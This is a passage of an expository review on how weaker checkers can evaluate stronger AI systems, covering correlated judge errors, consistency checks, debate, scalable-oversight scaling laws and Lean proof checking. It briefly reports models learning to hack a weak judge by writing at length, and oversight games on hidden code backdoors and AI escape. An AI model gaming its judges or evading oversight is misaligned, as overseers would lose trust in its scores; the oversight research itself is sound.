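*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) uses weaker assumptions to answer the narrower question of whether a system is more accurate than the average person who labelled the test. It estimates an upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy and a lower limit on the system's accuracy, then checks whether the system's lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit.

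The upper limit comes from how often people agree. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is no less likely to be right on questions that another annotator gets right, which is plausible because some questions are easy for everyone. Then, for annotators i and j:

agreement(i, j) ≥ P(both right) ≥ pᵢpⱼ

Averaging pᵢpⱼ over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives the square of the average accuracy. Therefore:

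average human accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

This limit counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which raises it when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues also calculate a lower figure that leaves out this self-agreement, but it is only an approximation and can fall below the annotators' true average accuracy. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of the questions. The approximate limit is then 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%.

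The lower limit comes from comparing the system with the annotators' pooled labels, such as their majority votes. As in the earlier formula for faulty answer keys, e is the share of labels that are wrong, a is the system's accuracy on the rest, and c is the share of the wrong labels that it repeats. Let r be the share of wrongly labelled questions that it answers correctly. Then:

agreement with pooled labels = a(1 − e) + ce

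true accuracy = a(1 − e) + re

The system's true accuracy is therefore at least as high as its agreement with the pooled labels if r is at least c. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a system that has learned the annotators' mistakes from similar data may violate it.

Suppose annotators agree with each other on 81% of questions on average, and a system agrees with their pooled labels on 93%. The average annotator is right at most √0.81 = 90% of the time, and the system is right at least 93% of the time, so the system is better by at least 3 percentage points. But the 81% and 93% are measured on a sample of questions. By the paper's formula for sampling error, it would take about 5,000 questions to be 95% confident that the system is better at all.

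Xu and colleagues applied the method to two older language tasks, classifying the sentiment of a sentence and natural language inference. The second task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Strict limit on average human accuracy | Approximate limit | Best system's agreement with pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
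| Sentiment, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Language inference | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

In an early version of the paper, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the approximate limits to calculate how confident they could be that the best system beat the average annotator. Their confidence was 99.99% for language inference and 62% for two-class sentiment. The result for five-class sentiment is inconclusive, because a system can be far more accurate than its lower limit. All three systems date from 2020, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

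Xu and colleagues also checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where the correct answer could be found by counting. Ten annotators labelled 100 pictures for each of two tasks, and both assumptions held. The researchers recommend collecting a few reliable answers for any new task to recheck the assumptions.

The method cannot rank two systems that both exceed the human level. Suppose that 6% of the pooled labels are wrong. A system that is always right agrees with 94% of them. A second system gives the right answer on 98% of the correctly labelled questions. On the mislabelled questions, it is right half the time and repeats the annotators' mistake half the time. Its agreement with the labels and its true accuracy are both 95.1%. The method would correctly certify both systems as better than an average annotator who is right at most 90% of the time. But it would set a higher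 lower limit on accuracy for the less accurate system, and it would not set an upper limit below 100% for either.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may still be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such exclusions.

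Suppose that each question has K options, of which one is correct, and that there is a specialist for each option. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. If the answer is yes, the question has an ordinary reference answer. If it is no, the evaluator knows one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A system that answers such a question incorrectly will pick the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), and a system that answers correctly never will. So:

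error rate = (K − 1) × share of answers that match the excluded option

For example, if a system picks the excluded option on 40 of 1,000 four-option questions, its error rate is about 3 × 4% = 12%, and its accuracy is about 88%.

Exclusions carry less information than full answers, so this estimate has a standard uncertainty of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a full answer key. The evaluator would need 3.3 times as many questions to match the key's precision, or 71 times as many if each question had 16 options and the system were right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining exclusions with whatever full answers are available.

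In experiments on five sets of test conditions, the estimates from exclusions alone differed by 2 to 4 points from the scores on the full answer keys. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the experiments tested the statistics but not whether specialists can reliably rule out options.

The formula also multiplies specialists' mistakes. If 1% of exclusions rule out the correct answer, a system that is always right will appear to have an error rate of 3% with four options and 15% with 16. The excluded options must also be selected at random. If specialists excluded only obviously wrong options, a capable system would rarely choose them even when it was mistaken, and its accuracy would look too high. The method needs questions with a fixed set of options, and it works best where ruling out one option is much easier than finding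 the right one.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many evaluators now use language models to judge answers, often in panels. A panel can correct its members' mistakes only if the members make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

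Models' errors can overlap more in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

A common way to express the cost of shared errors is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

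effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to a panel of models from seven families, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

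| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, based on five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

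Some of the measured correlation comes from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two judges that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two judges each err independently on 4% of two-option questions, and the key is wrong on a random 4%. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten small judges, but those judges were wrong over a third of the time. The three frontier judges were right on 91–93% of the comparisons, so a few bad labels would matter much more, and the true correlation of their errors could be well below 0.56.

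Bad labels are unlikely to explain all of the correlation between models' errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on several datasets. Even on a dataset of simple, carefully checked statements, such as that one number is larger than another, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.28.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different families. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows why lower correlation may not help much. If two judges are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong with probability:

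p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term depends only on how accurate the judges are. In one experiment, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

If three forecasters' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.77, the three-cornered hat method would recover only 23% of each forecaster's true error variance. The rest is shared by all three and cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another, so they would all seem about twice as precise as they are.

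Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, since it can treat a widely shared mistake as the true answer. On one of Kohli's language-inference datasets, it recovered 70.7% of the reference answers, while a majority vote recovered 72.0%. On another dataset, it recovered 89.5% and the vote recovered 88.7%. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate how often two models accept the same false claim. On a set of film reviews, the estimates were too low for most pairs of models.

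Shared errors are a particular problem for measuring progress, because if a new system stops making a mistake that the older ones share, the method may count the correction as an error. Newer methods try to estimate the shared errors as well. *CARE* (2026), for example, models hidden causes that affect every judge, such as a preference for long or formal answers. But agreement among the judges cannot show whether such a model includes the right causes.

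Shared errors do not invalidate Xu and colleagues' upper limit, but they make it less useful. For two AI judges that are each right on 92% of yes-or-no questions, the approximate limit on their average accuracy would be 92.3% if their errors were independent and 96.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

The lower limit can fail if the pooled labels come from AI models. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If this is also true of a system and the pooled labels, the limit holds only if the system is right on at least 37.5% of the questions where the labels are wrong. At the 87% overlap in the Colombian law test, that minimum rises to 46.5%.

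Yin and colleagues' method avoids errors that AI models share only with one another, because people supply the exclusions. It would still miss a misconception that a system shares with the specialists.

Shared errors can also make one system seem better than another on too little evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether ten judges preferred one group of responses to another. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each comparison once.

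Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept the pair share an error, whichever claim is true. On three datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted.

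The remaining shared errors were mostly consistent. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions.

Judges of very different ability seem to share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and small open ones, against 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, up from 90.0% for the six frontier judges, but the best three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%.

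## What can a weaker checker establish about a stronger system?

Comparing systems' answers cannot expose a mistake that they all make, but examining the reasoning in an answer sometimes can. Someone who cannot solve a problem may still be able to confirm that a particular step in a solution is wrong. Several methods of evaluating AI rely on this.

### One counterexample is enough

Suppose an AI system produces a long argument that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. Few readers could check every line. But if someone suggests trying n = 40, a reader needs only a calculator to confirm that 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The reader can then be sure the claim is false, even if the system is far more capable than they are.

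With help, a weaker checker can prove an answer wrong, but failing to find an error does not prove the answer right. The formula gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tried only those forty values would find no error. Finding a counterexample can be as hard as solving the original problem.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *witness* for evidence like n = 40. A witness proves that an answer contains an error, and a checker can verify it by looking at a small part of the answer. Other examples are a failing test case, a slip in algebra, and two lines that contradict each other. The approach suits subjects in which wrong answers generally have witnesses, such as mathematics and programming. It is much less suited to creative writing or policy advice.

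### Ranking systems by the errors others can prove

Marro and colleagues propose a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for what they call the "post-comprehension regime". This is a situation in which at least one of four conditions holds:

- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best systems.
- People cannot verify a proposed reference answer.
- People cannot judge a complete answer.
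- People cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

Under this method, AI models write the questions, answer them and look for errors. People only settle disputes about specific claims. An answer counts as correct if no critic, within a fixed limit on effort, produces evidence of a specific error that the judges uphold.

A model writes a question along with its own answer, and every other model tries to find fault with both. If the judges uphold any objection, the question is discarded. This screening stops a model from earning credit for impossible questions. The other models then answer the surviving questions. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or objects that it is wrong or too obscure to verify. After an objection, the two models can argue for up to five turns each, and a panel of uninvolved models votes. A unanimous vote is final, and people decide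 the cases where the panel is split. A rating system similar to the one used for chess players turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the seven other models attempted each of the 352 questions, for 2,464 answers. The four strongest models always wrote a valid question within five attempts, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 8 of the 44 areas. Screening left 1,897 answers. The panels upheld 566 objections to these, rejected 10 and passed 44 to human adjudicators. The adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and worked for about 90 hours in total.

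The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics contests, where 1 would mean an identical order. But four of the models scored between 82% and 98% in the contests, and the other four scored below 28%. A method that only separated these two groups, and ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can rank the best models, which is the task evaluators need help with.

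Marro and colleagues then replaced the people with each model in turn as final adjudicator. The ranking of the models as answerers either stayed the same or changed only in that two neighbouring models swapped places. It stayed the same even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. Marro and colleagues present this as a proxy for a future in which people adjudicate claims about superhuman systems.

### Why surviving criticism is not correctness

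The proxy is much easier than the superhuman case. People had decided only 44 of the objections to answers, about 2% of the results that went into the ranking, so even a poor replacement for them could hardly have changed the order. Most objections were also sound, so a judge that upheld every one would have matched the panels' verdict on 566 of the 576 they settled.

The judges also had very few errors by strong models to assess. The referee, GPT-5.4, was stronger than any of the eight models. It graded the top four as right on 97–99% of questions and the other four as right on 16–45%. At those rates, about 97% of the wrong answers came from the weaker four, so the weak judges were mostly assessing mistakes by models at roughly their own level.

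The judges' instructions also helped them by stating that if the answering model conceded a fault, this confirmed the objection. A superhuman system might not concede. In one case that the paper reproduces, GPT-3.5 noted that the answering model had admitted its errors, but still voted that the objection was wrong.

The referee agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts as a critic, although GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But their other accuracy scores for the critics imply that nearly all of these agreements were on a single verdict, presumably that an answer was wrong. If so, the 95% measures how often GPT-3.5's objections were sound, not how many errors it missed.

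Missed errors matter a great deal for measuring progress. If a system answers a share a of the questions correctly, and critics catch a share k of its wrong answers, then:

share proved wrong = k(1 − a)

Suppose an old system gets 20% of questions wrong and critics catch 90% of those errors, so they prove 18% of its answers wrong. A new system gets 25% wrong, but its errors are subtler and critics catch only 30% of them, so they prove 7.5% of its answers wrong. The new system looks far better although it is wrong more often.

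Sound proofs that answers are wrong set an upper limit on a system's accuracy, here 82% for the old system and 92.5% for the new one. To show an improvement, an evaluator also needs a lower limit for the new system that is above the old system's upper limit, and criticism can't supply a lower limit. This ranking also counts objections for obscurity, and an obscure answer can be correct, so even the upper limits may be too low.

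Some wrong answers certainly survived. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and judged 160 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 15–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their answers are correct, because two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, and strong models often share mistakes. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that later critics may refute answers that have survived so far. Evaluators can at least run stronger critics on the old questions and correct the ranking.

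### Answers that cannot all be right

A checker can also prove that a system has made an error without knowing the answer to any of the questions it asks. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses sets of questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule. If a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

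Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any person. The engine rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If White and Black swap positions and nothing else about the game changes, the rating should stay the same for whoever holds a given position. A forced move should not change the rating either, because the player has no choice. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so it should not change the rating.

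| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| Play a forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 0.02% |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 19.1% | 0.08% |

A superhuman chess engine can make errors that almost anyone can prove. In one position, rotating the board raised the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%, and a beginner can see that the two figures cannot both be right. Giving the engine four times as much search only halved the number of failures, and deliberately looking for bad positions found up to 40 times more large failures than random sampling did.

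The same idea works for forecasts. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it will not happen must add up to 100%. In 2023, the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points for 53% of the event pairs that Fluri and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, and for 11% of those they gave to GPT-4.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured such violations by the profit a bettor could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its negation, where failure meant a violation at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

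Frontier models now pass the simple checks almost everywhere, according to Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who set a harder one. Suppose a model thinks a news source is 70% likely to be careful, and that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is not. The probability of the claim must then be:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate conversations. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded.

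Answers can pass such a check and still be false, because it only tests whether they are coherent. If two routes to the same number give different results, their errors must add up to at least the difference. If the results are the same, both could be right or both could be wrong by the same amount. The loops of clock frequencies had the same weakness. In Potash's test, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. But even where the two routes nearly agreed, the direct answers for probabilities near 50% were off by about 5 to 10 percentage points on average.

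A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still useless. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship between consistency and accuracy depended heavily on the check. Across a range of forecasters, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For violations of the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that were more consistent on this check tended to be less accurate on the second set.

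Repairing the inconsistencies doesn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several repair methods on forecasts from GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and reduced the forecasting error by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but increased the error by 4.0%. The most accurate method, which used a small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning, reduced the error by 9.3% but left some violations in place. The consistency of the repaired forecasts therefore can't be used to rank these three methods by accuracy.

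Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts more consistent, even if the training doesn't aim for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work that found this effect after training a model on how events turned out. An evaluator can reasonably treat fewer consistency violations as a hint that a new system has improved, unless its developer trained it on the consistency checks.

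### Letting two systems argue

Many wrong answers break no simple rule, so a checker needs another way to find the flaw. One option is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, partly because they expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judges and several AI judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single copy argued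 for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

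The human result supports debate as an aid to judgement, but 57.6% is far too low for measuring progress. If a judge accepts a share t of a system's right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the system's score is:

score = ta + f(1 − a)

If a judge accepts a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong answers from each of two systems, the systems' scores differ by (a₂ − a₁)(t − f), where a₁ and a₂ are their true accuracies. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on both kinds of answer has t = 0.576 and f = 0.424. With this judge, a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as a gain of about 1.5 points, and an evaluator would need at least 40 times as many questions to detect it as with a perfect judge.

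Asking more questions would not help if the new system were more persuasive but no more accurate. Suppose both systems are right on 80% of questions, but the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers is 10 percentage points higher for the new system. The new system's score would then be 2 points higher than the old one's, a larger increase than the genuine 10-point improvement produced.

Models trained against a weaker judge can learn to exploit it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that trained models through debate under a weaker AI judge. Without limits on its turn, the critic soon dominated by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The paper concludes that the models will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

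Debate works better when the judge checks the arguments instead of only weighing them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a stronger model proposed an answer, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairings.

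In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims itself. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it judged without a critic, but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains little from a critic whose claims it does not check. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single criticism.

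### When the gap widens

A method that works for a slightly stronger system may fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different abilities play four games in which a weaker side tries to supervise or catch a stronger one. They fitted curves to the results to estimate how often the weaker side would succeed at a given gap in general ability. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

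| Game | The weaker side's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the best of the four, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate models, each supervising the next stronger one. Success generally fell as the gap between the checker and the system grew.

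The exact percentages depend on early-2025 models, simplified games and the fitted curves. In three of the games, the stronger side was also trying to deceive or evade the weaker one, and a system that is not trying to hide its errors should be easier to check. Still, a checker's success rate clearly depends on the capability gap between it and the system, so a single rate cannot describe a checking method in general.

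### Trying a checker where the answer is known

The researchers could measure the success rates above only because they could tell who was right. This suggests a way to validate a checking method before relying on it. Evaluators try it on tasks where a stronger referee exists, measure how often it accepts right and wrong answers, and then extend it to tasks without one. Elasky and colleagues trace one version to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called "sandwiching", in which non-experts use an AI system to reach judgments that experts then grade. The system's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

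Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because tests or stored solutions settled which answers were right, so the researchers could see exactly where debate helped the judge. They hope the method will extend to tasks such as designing experiments, but present this as a hypothesis. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a referee for weaker models, which is less reliable than using tests or stored solutions because GPT-5.4 may make some of the same mistakes as those models.

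Metrologists relied on a similar overlap when they replaced the prototype kilogram, but they compared the old and new standards at 1 kilogram and then used the new method at the same mass. An AI evaluator has to apply a checking method to harder tasks and stronger systems than any in the overlap. The error rates measured in the overlap may not hold for those tasks and systems, particularly the share of wrong answers that the checker catches.

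Evaluators can estimate that share by planting errors in correct answers and counting how many the checker finds. This gives a value for k in the earlier formula, but planted errors may be easier to find than those a capable system makes itself. A better test would use natural errors and widen the gap between checker and system in stages. For example, evaluators could use judges from several older generations to check a current system on problems with known answers. If the oldest judges catch nearly as many errors as the newest, evaluators can reasonably trust the newest judges on a system somewhat stronger than the current one. If the catch rate falls steadily as the gap widens, part of any apparent improvement in the next system may come from errors its judges missed.

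## Which checks do not depend on anyone's judgement?

Anyone with pencil and paper can confirm that 1,000,000,007 × 1,000,000,009 = 1,000,000,016,000,000,063, even if they could never have found those factors themselves. The multiplication is just as convincing if a system far more capable than any person found the factors. A check like this is an anchor, because its result does not depend on any judge being as capable as the system. An anchor must also be sound, meaning that it does not accept wrong answers to the question asked.

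The judges in the debate experiments accepted some share f of wrong answers, but a sound check keeps f at zero however capable the system is. The earlier formula, score = ta + f(1 − a), then becomes:

score = ta

The check's score is a × t, where a is the system's true accuracy and t is the share of its right answers that the check confirms. Since t cannot exceed 1, the score is a lower limit on accuracy. Criticism alone cannot provide this limit. Suppose critics prove 45% of an old system's answers wrong, and the check confirms 60% of a new system's answers to the same questions. The old system is right at most 55% of the time and the new one at least 60%, so the new one is more accurate on those questions.

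### A small program that checks every step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of the proof against a fixed set of rules. Under one rule, for example, a proof of P and a proof of "if P then Q" together give a proof of Q. Whatever P is about, the kernel checks that the P in the first proof matches the P in the second, and rejects the step if it doesn't.

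*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematics collaboration, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. The kernel rechecks whatever the programs that search for proofs produce, so those programs can be complicated and unreliable.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one because the checker follows only one path. If a proof has 50 steps and there are 10 plausible moves at each, a blind search faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, while the kernel checks only 50 steps. Checking those steps takes the same work however hard the proof was to find.

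Real proofs can be enormous. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 175,187 files with no accompanying paper. Compiling them took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, far less time than a person would need to read them.

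### A hypothesis that no experiment could refute

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

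Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out a factor that matters little for large puzzles, it is:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unspecified constant. Ignoring that constant, dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method beats 2^(cn) on large enough puzzles for any c > 0. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

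Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the method with this running time just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. No computer could store such a puzzle, so nobody could have confirmed the result by timing the program, and a proof was the only possible check.

OpenAI supplied a proof, written for the proof-checking software Lean, that refuted a hypothesis on which computer science had relied for nearly 30 years. People came to understand the proof later. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report by Xu Yue (许, 2026) for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, says that Ryan Williams of MIT led the outside experts who prepared the result for release, with Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so the team rewrote it. A working group planned to produce a fully readable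 proof and hold review meetings. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof, and the paper's web page lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Fortnow had not verified the proof personally but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

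The kernel establishes that a proof proves the statement in the code. Somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the intended one. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes this as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

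This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required a, b and c to be equal positive numbers, the statement would reduce to the claim that 2aⁿ never equals aⁿ, which is true and has a very short proof that Lean would accept.

Even experts can find a statement hard to read. The company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and in mid-November the Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The project regards the proof's existence as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a random slip in so many definitions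 would probably make the statement false.

People can also claim more than the code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

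For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper does. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

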